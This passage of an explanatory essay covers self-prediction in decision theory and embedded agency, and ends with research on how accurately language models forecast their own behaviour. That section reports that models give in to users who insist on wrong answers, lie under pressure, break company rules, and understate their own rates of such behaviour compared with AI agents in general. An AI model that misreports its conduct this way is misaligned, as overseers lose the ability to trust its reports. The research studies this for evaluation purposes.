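The models of deliberation described so far assume that an agent who finds an option best becomes more confident of taking it. But people often have evidence that they won't take the option they find best. A woman may be sure that she should get up but know that she has slept in on nine mornings out of ten. Getting up looks better to her whatever she expects to do, so any rule that seeks the good will keep raising her credence in getting up until she is almost certain, even though her record suggests that she shouldn't be.

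Suppose the record covers 100 mornings. On 80 of them she didn't think about whether to get up, and she got up on 4 of those. On the other 20 she concluded that getting up was best, and she got up on 6. Before she thinks about it today, her credence that she will get up is therefore 0.1. Once she concludes that getting up is best, her credence rises to 0.3, the rate for the 20 mornings when she reached that conclusion. This satisfies Joyce's condition β, which requires her credence that she will choose an option to rise when she learns that the option looks better. Repeating the reasoning gives her no grounds to raise it further, because she had reached the same conclusion on all 20 of those mornings, so she can become certain only by disregarding her record.

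### May a free agent ignore its record?

Joyce thinks she may. In a 2007 passage that Liu and Price quote, he wrote that someone who is still deciding, and who takes the choice to be free, "need not" fit their beliefs about what they will do to the evidence they already have. He calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*. On this view, a decision creates new evidence. Once the woman has decided to get up, she knows that she has, and if her decisions control what she does, that knowledge outweighs anything she could infer from other mornings.

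Joyce limits the thesis to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and thinks depend entirely on her decision. If the woman in bed saw on the 14 bad mornings that she should get up but never decided to, the thesis applies, and she can simply decide today. But if she decided each time and then sank back into the pillow, her decisions don't control what she does, and her record is still good evidence of what she will do today.

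Even where the thesis applies, its justification is disputed. Joyce follows Velleman, who adapted Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a doctor who announces where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse will go wherever the doctor says, so the doctor can name any of several rooms without risk of being wrong, even if he already has conclusive evidence about which room it will be. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, objects that a belief isn't justified now just because it would be justified once someone held it. She imagines a boy, Carlo, whose beliefs about his Christmas presents always come true because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Before Carlo forms a belief, he has no evidence that he will get a teddy bear rather than something else. If he talks himself into expecting the bear, he is engaging in wishful thinking, even though he will be right.

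Liu and Price raise a similar puzzle about a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore prior evidence that the coin is biased. Choice must therefore differ from the coin in some further way, and Liu and Price find the difference in a remark Ramsey made in 1929. Ramsey wrote that when we deliberate about an act, whether we do it isn't something "of which we are trying to discover the truth" but something we can make true or false. On this reading, the woman decides to get up and believes she will because she has decided, rather than first forming that belief without support.

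Liu and Price therefore think Joyce's "need not" is too weak, because it suggests that she could weigh her record while deciding and is merely allowed not to. They hold that by deciding she stops treating her choice as a question for evidence at all. This is a better answer to Fernandes than Joyce's version, but it gives less guidance on how confident the woman should be afterwards. If she has often failed to carry out her decisions, even a firm decision is only moderate evidence that she will get out of bed.

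### Statistics that cap the forecast

In the Murder Lesion, Mary's evidence about her present choice is statistical: 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and 10% of people without it. Constrained updating never lets her set these rates aside, so

P(shoot) = 0.8 × P(lesion) + 0.1 × (1 − P(lesion)) = 0.1 + 0.7 × P(lesion),

which stays between 0.1 and 0.8. Joyce raises his objection to this in a footnote about the version where shooting is better whether or not she has the lesion.

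Each time Mary sees that shooting is best, β raises her credence that she will shoot, and the formula then raises her credence that she has the lesion. When her credence in shooting reaches 0.8, she is certain that she has the lesion and would miss. In this version, shooting and missing is still better than refraining, but her credence in shooting can't rise any further. That leaves a 20% chance that she won't shoot, which Joyce says is incompatible with seeing herself as "fully free in the matter of shooting."

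Whether this is a defect in the case depends on how the lesion works. Joyce's footnote concerns a lesion that causes the act directly, not through the agent's desires. If the lesion instead works only by changing what people believe and want, the rates of 80% and 10% are averages over people who valued shooting differently. They need not apply to someone who has just worked out that shooting is best, just as the woman's overall rate of one morning in ten need not apply once she has thought about getting up. On this account, Mary's cap comes from using statistics about too broad a group, and she should drop it.

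But Joyce also says, in setting up the case, that not everyone has the nerve to pull the trigger. Suppose that everyone with the lesion decides to shoot, and one in five then finds that their finger won't move. If Mary knows she has the lesion, she is right to give refraining a credence of 0.2, and her beliefs are coherent. Her only mistake is to count shooting among the things she fully controls. She can decide only to *try* to shoot, and she can be sure that she will try.

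Herrmann's account of control in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023) allows for such an agent. On this account, an agent takes itself to control a matter if its probabilities track how desirable it finds the possibilities. The condition has a strong form, for complete control, and a weak form, for trying. So the footnote describes a defective case only if Mary is supposed to have complete control over whether she shoots. Otherwise, it describes an ordinary human limitation, which deliberation models need to allow for by distinguishing "I will try" from "I will succeed".

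### When someone announces the choice in advance

A reliable predictor's announcement, like a track record, is evidence about a choice. Suppose a friend tells the man in Damascus that he will flee, and the friend judges by the same signs as Death, so the two always make the same forecast. Evidential autonomy lets an agent set a forecast aside as evidence about his own choice, but not as evidence about the state of the world. The friend's forecast shows that the book lists Aleppo, and Full Information requires the man to use that. He should therefore stay in Damascus, however likely he seemed to flee.

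However, if everyone who heard such a forecast defied it, the book couldn't still be right about those people nine times in ten. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Researchers then show a prediction to Bob, a rebel, who does something if the machine gives it a probability below one half and otherwise doesn't. No probability the machine could show him would be accurate, even if it had complete information about him and he chose by a fixed rule. A forecast's reliability when kept secret therefore doesn't show how reliable it would be if the agent heard it.

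Bob's case also challenges Joyce's claim that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, a forecast that he will do something gives him a reason not to. Liu and Price discuss the opposite character, who does what he predicted in order to prove himself right. They answer that his reason is his memory of having made the prediction, not his present credence.

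Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* asks what causal decision theory recommends to someone with *foreknowledge*, meaning knowledge of future events that was caused by those events. Suppose an agent can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars, and a reliable oracle that has seen the future reports that she will take the 1 dollar. Gallow says she should take the 100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what she wants or what either choice would bring about. If she forms the intention to take the 100 and watches herself carry it out, she should become less and less confident that the oracle was right.

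An agent shouldn't treat as fixed something that its own deliberation could change. Even if she knows she will take the 1 dollar, the 100 is still available to her. Gallow compares treating it as unavailable to staying in bed on the day of an important meeting. The sleeper reasons that the meeting is the only reason to get up, and that he already knows he will miss it, so he may as well sleep. But he knows he will miss it only because he knows he will sleep in, and he would lose that knowledge by getting up.

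Reuben Stern proposes a rival theory in which the agent values each option while holding the foreknowledge fixed. Suppose an oracle tells an agent that her lungs will blacken, and nothing but smoking is likely to blacken them. On Stern's theory, she should smoke, since her lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow replies that if she smokes and dies of lung cancer, her choice killed her, and she could have lived by refraining. He also returns to the choice between 1 dollar and 100, but this time the oracle reports only that the agent will be 100 dollars richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed, the two options have equal value, so on Stern's theory she may take the 1 dollar.

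In these cases the agent's forecast makes no difference to what causal decision theory recommends, but it can when the agent has foreknowledge of an outcome. Gallow describes a choice between flipping a black coin, which lands heads two thirds of the time, and a white coin, which lands tails two thirds of the time. If the agent flips the black coin, they win 90 dollars on heads and lose 90 on tails. If they flip the white coin, they neither win nor lose money. An oracle reports that whichever coin the agent flips will land tails.

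Let p be her credence that she will flip black. If she does flip black, it lands tails and she loses 90. If she flips white, the prophecy was about the white coin and reveals nothing about the black one, which would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = 30. So

U(black) = −90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 120p.

Black looks better than white when p is below 0.25 and worse when p is above 0.25. This is decision instability again, which Gallow regards as a real but not new problem for causal decision theory. She knows only that the coin she actually flips will land tails, not that it will land tails whatever she does, so it isn't obvious that she should refuse the bet.

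In another of his cases, foreknowledge makes each choice look better the more the agent expects to make it. A poor man going into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would take all his savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If he is going to buy armour, the armour is probably what saves him, but if he isn't, he will survive without it, and buying it would waste his savings and add a risk of dying. If survival is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1, buying is better when his credence that he will buy is above 0.2, and worse when it is below. A record of never spending money might put his credence below 0.2 and so settle that he shouldn't buy, unless he is entitled to set that record aside.

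### Resolving to do something difficult

Vavova argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek's case for act credences misses the real puzzle because his examples are too easy, since nobody who chooses the white wine worries about failing to order it. She borrows a harder example from Berislav Marušić. Someone is thinking of running a marathon, which takes months of training, and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. She seems to have to choose between irrationality, insincerity and giving up. Vavova thinks women face the same problem when deciding whether to pursue philosophy, where they hold an estimated 16.6% of full-time jobs.

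Vavova's proposed solution starts with a second runner, who never gives up on training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But Vavova thinks the runners should view their own chances differently, because the first can decide whether to keep training, while nobody can decide to win a lottery. If the first runner treats her likely failure as outside her control, like a lottery result, she makes a factual mistake and may cause the failure. Vavova still wants her to use the record as evidence of how hard the training will be, so that she can arrange support. Similarly, a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may choose a method that is bound to fail.

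This is why Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't crowd it out. She admits that she hasn't worked out how to represent the difference. Perhaps the runner's credence in failing should be lower than the known chance of failure, but this breaks the widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps the runner's record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so she should hold her estimate less firmly.

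Part of the puzzle disappears if starting a course of action doesn't require believing that one will finish it. Suppose finishing the marathon is worth 10 to the runner, dropping out −2 and never starting 0. With a 30% chance of finishing, starting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6, so she can reasonably begin without deceiving herself. The rest of the puzzle remains because a resolution to train for months isn't one present choice. She can decide to run today, but that doesn't settle whether she will run on a wet morning in February, and Joyce's thesis doesn't cover that later choice.

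### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example of this gap between present and later choices in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, who has the time and is the best person for the job, to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting someone else do it. Only his own choices would prevent him from writing it.

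Suppose a review by him is worth 10, a review by somebody else 6, and no review 0, and that he gives himself a 20% chance of writing it if he accepts. Accepting is then worth 2 and declining 6. Accepting would look better only if he were more than 60% confident of finishing.

*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that what a person ought to do now depends on what they would actually do later, so the professor should decline. *Possibilists* hold that he should accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best thing he can do. They can point out that his forecast sounds like an excuse. As David Enoch observes, someone who ought to save a drowning child can't excuse themselves by saying "but I'm not gonna". Marušić adds that a person evades responsibility for a choice that is up to him if he predicts it when he should be making it.

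White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends a limited use of such forecasts. He agrees that what someone is unwilling to do *now* can't reduce their reasons for doing it now, which is why the answer about the child fails. But what they will be unwilling to do later can matter. In his example, someone would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once she is on the line, and an email would be better than a cruel call. They can send the email because they doubt they would keep a resolution made before the call, while still accepting that the cruelty would have been their own doing.

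White also denies that when a person uses a forecast, their reasons count only to the extent that they are likely to act on them. For example, a man who has committed a serious crime stands outside a police station and expects that if he goes in, he will walk out again without confessing. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

The professor's forecast is harder to set aside than that of the woman in bed. She can overturn her forecast that she will sleep in by deciding to get up, and it has no bearing on how good getting up would be. The professor's forecast is about what would happen if he accepted, which a causal decision theorist has to estimate. He may decide wholeheartedly today to write the review, but if such decisions have usually lapsed by the time the book arrives, today's decision hardly changes the odds that he will write it. In the terms used for the man in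 Damascus, "if I accept, I will put it off" describes a state, at least as long as the professor can do nothing now to change it. If he can, perhaps by promising the editor a draft of the first page tonight, he has another option to consider, with its own forecast.

Ramsey allowed that a person can predict their own future act, but "only by dissociating one's future self", in words that Liu and Price quote. This fairly describes what is uncomfortable about the professor's reasoning, but it isn't an argument for accepting. If the professor accepts and never writes the review, the editor gains nothing from his having identified with his future self.

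Still, White thinks that comparing expected values permits too much. Pierre, for example, has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it now, while it will impress people. Another man expects to abandon his diet within days, so he eats pizza at lunch. Their forecasts and calculations may be correct, but they are giving in to temptations they had already judged insufficient reason to act. White proposes that people may not use an expected failing as a reason to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better or stronger. By this standard, the professor may decline so that the editor gets a review from someone else, but not because he would rather spend the month fishing, if he has already judged that the review matters more.

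## How do artificial agents that predict their own actions choose?

Professor Procrastinate may misjudge what he will do, but he knows what a finished review is worth. An artificial agent can also misjudge what its options are worth. If all it knows about them comes from a model that predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world, a forecast of its own choice can distort the outcome it expects from each option. Researchers on *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they model, illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*.

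### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it wants money. It values each option by what its model predicts given that it takes that option. Suppose it is certain, for whatever reason, that it will take the 5. What it expects from the 10 then depends on

P(gets 10 | takes the 10) = P(gets 10 and takes the 10) / P(takes the 10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Nothing in the agent's beliefs determines what the 10 would bring, so it could fill the gap with any number. If it fills the gap with 0, the 5 looks better and it takes the 5. Its forecast has come true, and it has seen nothing that conflicts with its low opinion of the 10.

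Levi's requirement that every option remain a serious possibility would stop the agent from being certain of its choice, but the agent could still misjudge an option's value. An agent that gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking the 10 has a well-defined expected utility for taking it, but that value can still be 0. The causal formula avoids this problem only because it takes the utility of each option in each state as given. An agent that has to learn those utilities can get them wrong.

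### Making the agent try everything

One remedy is to make the agent choose at random on, say, 1% of its choices. It will eventually take the 10, receive 10 dollars and correct its model. After that, it will still take the 5 about once in 200 choices, losing an average of 2.5 cents per choice.

A sensible agent may explore without being forced to. Suppose it is 99% sure that the 10 pays nothing, and it has 1,000 choices left. Trying the 10 once lowers its expected immediate payoff by 4.90 dollars, but the 1% chance of discovering that it can earn 5 dollars more on every later choice is worth about 50 dollars. If it is instead 99% sure that taking the 10 ends the game with nothing, trying it risks nearly 5,000 dollars, so the agent never does and never finds out whether it was right. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call such beliefs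 dogmatic and note that ordinary curiosity is often too weak to overcome them.

Forced exploration overcomes these beliefs, but sometimes they are true. Some agents that explore provably end up behaving optimally, yet Meulemans and colleagues warn that the same exploration can incapacitate them. Both can hold because any behaviour counts as optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

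Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured the downsides of boldness and caution in a simple gamble. One of two levers usually gives a higher reward, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an agent that assumed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 0.65. A cautious agent, which judged each lever by the worse of the two kinds of world, had a rate of 0.04. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best possible play was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an agent that knew the true rate.

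### When the world responds to the agent's policy

Random trials can also mislead an agent. They show what happens when the agent takes an action as an exception, which may differ from what would happen if it took that action regularly, when something in the environment responds to the agent's *policy*, the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action.

In 2021 James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied *value-based* reinforcement learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy. These learners estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. Aryal and colleagues report that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only actions that are best given that the environment is responding to that policy. It may fail to converge to an optimal policy.

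Aryal and colleagues' small version of Newcomb's problem shows why. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy but doesn't see which action the agent draws from it. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, whichever action the agent draws.

A learner that starts at p = 0.5 therefore earns 5 on average when it takes one box and 6 when it takes both. It shifts towards taking both, and its earnings fall. When p reaches 0, it earns 2 from taking both boxes and 1 when it occasionally tries taking one. If it had always taken one box, it would have averaged 9. The learner has reached the causal decision theorist's answer by trial and error, and further exploration confirms it.

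In the Death in Damascus problem, some learners can't settle on a policy. Suppose Death reads the man's policy, and the man nearly always goes to the city where he has fared better. Death will usually be in that city, so the man's estimate for it falls until he switches to the other city, where the same thing happens. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always follows its higher estimate can't adopt that policy, but one that adjusts its probabilities in small steps can reach it.

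Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies instead of single actions. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box with probability p is worth 2 + 7p, so the agent always takes one box. It switches to taking both when the predictor's accuracy drops below 55%. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus. If the man picks between the two cities with equal probability, he has a 50% chance of surviving, provided that Death can foresee the probabilities but not the pick. Plommer's argument about mixed acts requires the same condition.

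The agent uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent prepares for the worst of the hypotheses to which it has no good basis for assigning probabilities. But in Newcomb's problem the programmers give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. It takes one box because it evaluates policies. This shows what a learner in such an environment should aim for, but not how it could discover that the environment depends on its policy.

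### Programs that predict each other

Prediction is also difficult when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. A program could also check a prediction of its next action and then do the opposite, so that no such prediction could be right.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed in *Reflective Oracles* how to avoid both problems, at least in theory. A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number p, even if the program consults the same oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs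 1 half the time, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can do this consistently for every such program.

These programs can be used to build causal decision theorists. An agent with two options asks the oracle, in effect, whether the second has the higher expected utility, and acts on the answer. If the options tie, the oracle's random answer determines the choice. When several such agents play a game, the probabilities of their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

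The oracle's odds must keep a player's options tied. In matching pennies, if the oracle made the first player show heads more than half the time, the second player would always show tails, and the first player's options would no longer tie. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to ratifiability, since tossing the coin is ratifiable here and always choosing the same side is not.

These agents avoid the five-and-ten problem by assumption. In one example, an agent receives 20 dollars for one action and 15 for the other. Unlike the five-and-ten agent, it has a separate program, supplied by its designer, that computes what each action would bring, so it never has to work this out from a forecast of what it will do.

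In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein applied reflective oracles to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats simpler ones as more likely, and plans without limit. No computer program can run AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include worlds that contain another AIXI. The three used the oracles to describe a version whose hypotheses do include such worlds.

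*Self-AIXI*, introduced by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023, forms beliefs about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the best next action, assuming that it will behave as it predicts afterwards. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about the world, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions.

### One model for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues remove that separation. Their agent's hypotheses are about whole *universes*. A universe λ assigns probabilities to the entire sequence of the agent's actions and its *percepts*, which are its observations and rewards. It therefore covers the agent as well as everything around it. The agent starts with a credence w(λ) in each universe and averages their predictions:

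ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) · λ(h),

where h is a history of actions and percepts. The average, ρ, gives the agent two kinds of prediction. The *self-model*, ρ(a | h), is the probability that it will take action a after history h. The *environment model*, ρ(e | h, a), is the probability that it will then receive percept e.

After acting, the agent updates its credences on its own action, before it sees the result:

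w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

After an agent acts, it gives more credence to universes in which it was likely to take that action. If those universes contain other agents, its expectations about them change too.

The agent also makes this update hypothetically, for each action it is considering. This is the evidential formula with universes in place of states. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. They argue that a causal calculation treats an action as an intervention from outside the world, while an embedded agent's deliberation is part of that world. A causal decision theorist needn't accept this argument, because the man in Damascus can be part of the world and still ask what his choice would cause.

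### Where the self-model enters a choice

Meulemans and colleagues describe two kinds of planner. The first plans indefinitely far ahead and ignores its self-model. It replaces the self-model with each possible policy in turn and uses the environment model to predict the results. When it compares the policies, it gives no separate weight to its forecast of its own choice.

The second kind plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A one-step planner values an action a by

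Q(a) = (1 − γ) · (expected immediate reward) + γ · (expected value of what follows),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives the future. To calculate what follows, it assumes that its later actions will be the ones its self-model predicts. A planner that looks k steps ahead chooses its next k actions for itself and leaves the rest to the self-model. So the self-model enters the choice as a forecast of *later* actions and never as a reason for or against the present one.

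In the professor's case, a planner of the first kind values accepting the invitation at 10, because it assumes it will then choose the best action, which is to write the review. A one-step planner whose self-model gives a 20% chance of writing values accepting at 2, so it declines, which is worth 6. But if it had accepted, it would have written the review, because writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. Its self-model is therefore wrong, and the planner may never discover the error if it keeps declining.

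The self-model learns from the actions that planning produced, so it describes the agent as it is after planning. But while planning, the agent consults a version of the self-model from before the current round. It updates the self-model only after it acts, so its forecast changes from one choice to the next. Skyrms's deliberators instead revise their forecasts within a single choice, feeding unfinished calculations back in as they move toward deliberational equilibrium.

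Planning on top of a self-model can make a short-sighted planner more far-sighted. Once the self-model has learned to predict the choices of one-step planning, planning one step further amounts to two-step planning, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI under certain conditions, and conjectured that one of these holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they construct an environment and a simplicity-based prior with which the agent's dogmatic beliefs keep it from ever learning to respond optimally. An agent that keeps increasing the number of steps avoids this particular failure.

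### Why an action is evidence about similar agents

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. One of the agents is 60% confident that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's choice as independent of its own. Its self-model gives cooperating and defecting an even chance. Its credences are then:

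| | Other is a copy | Other is independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Only this agent cooperates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.2, so defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. Neither agent's choice affects the other's in any universe; the choices are linked only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

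The agent's forecast of its own choice does not affect the ranking. If the self-model gave cooperation a probability of 0.9, the values would be 1.92 and 1.72, which also differ by 0.2. The ranking depends on whether the agent is more than 50% confident that it is facing a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues show that repeated play can create this confidence. In their example, two identical agents don't know that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives the copy hypothesis an initial credence α. After k rounds in which both have defected, they start to cooperate if

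α > m / (1 + m),

where m is the prior probability that an agent's policy would have defected in all k rounds. If α is 0.4, both defect in the first round. If half of the possible policies, weighted by credence, defect in that round, the threshold then drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and both agents cooperate from then on. Each has taken the matching choices as evidence that the other is a copy.

If α is too low, the agents defect forever. When a quarter of the prior belongs to policies that would always defect against a defector, α has to be above 0.2 to prevent this. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two different agents. They also prove that a prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent, but this doesn't show that the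 link is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

### What the agents converge to

An agent's predictions can become reliable only if its hypotheses don't rule out the truth. Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of truth*, which means that for some constant C > 0, ρ gives every possible history at least C times its true probability. This condition holds if the agent starts with positive credence in the true universe.

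This is hard because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's actions depend on its hypotheses. Suppose we add one agent's policy to the list of policies that a second agent considers possible. The second agent may now choose differently, so its new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may then change the first agent's choices. The set of hypotheses has to be rich enough from the start to include the agents that use it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this in one version with reflective oracles, and in another with a similar device that answers questions about the agents' shared predictive model. No computer can implement either version exactly, and all the agents must consult the same oracle.

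Their central theorem concerns a game repeated forever, in which the players see each other's past actions and know their own payoffs. Each player plans indefinitely far ahead. Its beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they also give every finite history some positive probability, so that no option has an undefined value. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players are in an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium*. This means that

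- each player's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and
- those beliefs differ from the true probabilities of what will happen by at most ε.

The second condition covers what the players will actually do and see, but hardly covers what would happen if one of them acted differently. Suppose two agents always cooperate, and each gets a payoff of 2. One agent may believe that if it defected, its partner would too, leaving it with a payoff of 1. Another agent may believe that its partner would cooperate regardless, so defecting would give it a payoff of 3. Both predict that cooperation will continue, but only the first has a reason to keep cooperating. As the probability of defecting falls to zero, actual play provides less and less evidence about which agent is right.

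To judge such beliefs from outside, Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents evaluate departures using the same distribution over possible universes. Agents that start with identical beliefs approach such an equilibrium in repeated games. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if the shared distribution treats their choices as linked. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because that concept assumes the other player's policy would stay the same if one player changed theirs.

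When agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, the theory guarantees much less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent that always takes the 5 because it expects nothing from the 10 is therefore in such an equilibrium. It predicts its own behaviour and rewards perfectly, and acts optimally given its beliefs.

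## What happens when a language model is trained to forecast its own behaviour?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and GPT, predicts text by assigning a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the text is a conversation with an AI assistant, the model's forecast of what the assistant will do next is also the assistant's *policy*. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the assistant taking 5 dollars when it could take 10, the assistant takes the 5 nine times in ten. The agents in the previous section had a planner that could overrule the self-model, but this system acts by drawing from the forecast.

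A language model can also state a forecast in words. If it writes "I will probably overspend" before planning a purchase, the forecast becomes an input to its reasoning, because it plans from text that includes that sentence. The man in Damascus uses his forecast in this way. The forecast may instead be a report to people, as when a developer asks a model how often it would back down if a user wrongly contradicted it.

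A model's report about its own behaviour can be wrong even though the same model produces both. The model responds to the developer's question based on one piece of text and to the user's objection based on another, and the two responses need not agree.

### How accurate are the reports?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared what models predict about their own behaviour with what they do. They used nine public evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They tested nine models from six labs. Six were small or medium-sized, and three were among the strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Those three were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

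In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and a user then insists on a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in for each exam subject, then asked it to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates. They gave a score of 0 to any model that predicted the same rate for every subject. The next table shows the average correlations over models and evaluations.

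| Source of the prediction | What it had to go on | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same measured behaviour | 0.28 |
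| The model, asked about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | No questions to any model | 0.53 |

More information improves the forecasts, but asking the model about itself does not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so the general question may be no better than the personal one, but it is at least as good. Each model's answers about itself also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

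This is unsurprising for exam subjects, because nearly the same ones are hard for all models. But in the evaluations of whether an agent follows a company's policy, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and each model's predictions about itself captured little of it. Part of this failure may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation, since the models saw only the start of each one.

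When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models consistently gave a lower rate for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. In a follow-up test, 72% of the answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tended to answer the personal question with a statement of policy ("I would not") and the general one with an estimate of frequency. This resembles Moran's distinction between answering "What will I do?" by making a decision and answering it from evidence. For a developer who wants to know how often something will go wrong, a stated decision isn't much use unless the model reliably does what it decides to do.

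The strongest models' reports were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models. The difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Can a model know things about itself that others can't?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues had earlier got a more favourable result with narrower questions. They asked models to predict one feature of a single reply, such as its second letter or whether it would favour the short-term option. The models did this poorly at first, so the researchers *fine-tuned* them, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Each example paired a question about a hypothetical reply with the correct answer.

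They then fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of record of the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in the record, the second model should have done as well. But Llama 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

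In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from a different model, without including any questions about hypothetical replies. Where its replies had changed, its self-predictions matched the new reply 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. They concluded that models have *privileged access* to their own behaviour, meaning they have information about it that an outsider with the same training data lacks.

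The advantage did not extend to every task. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

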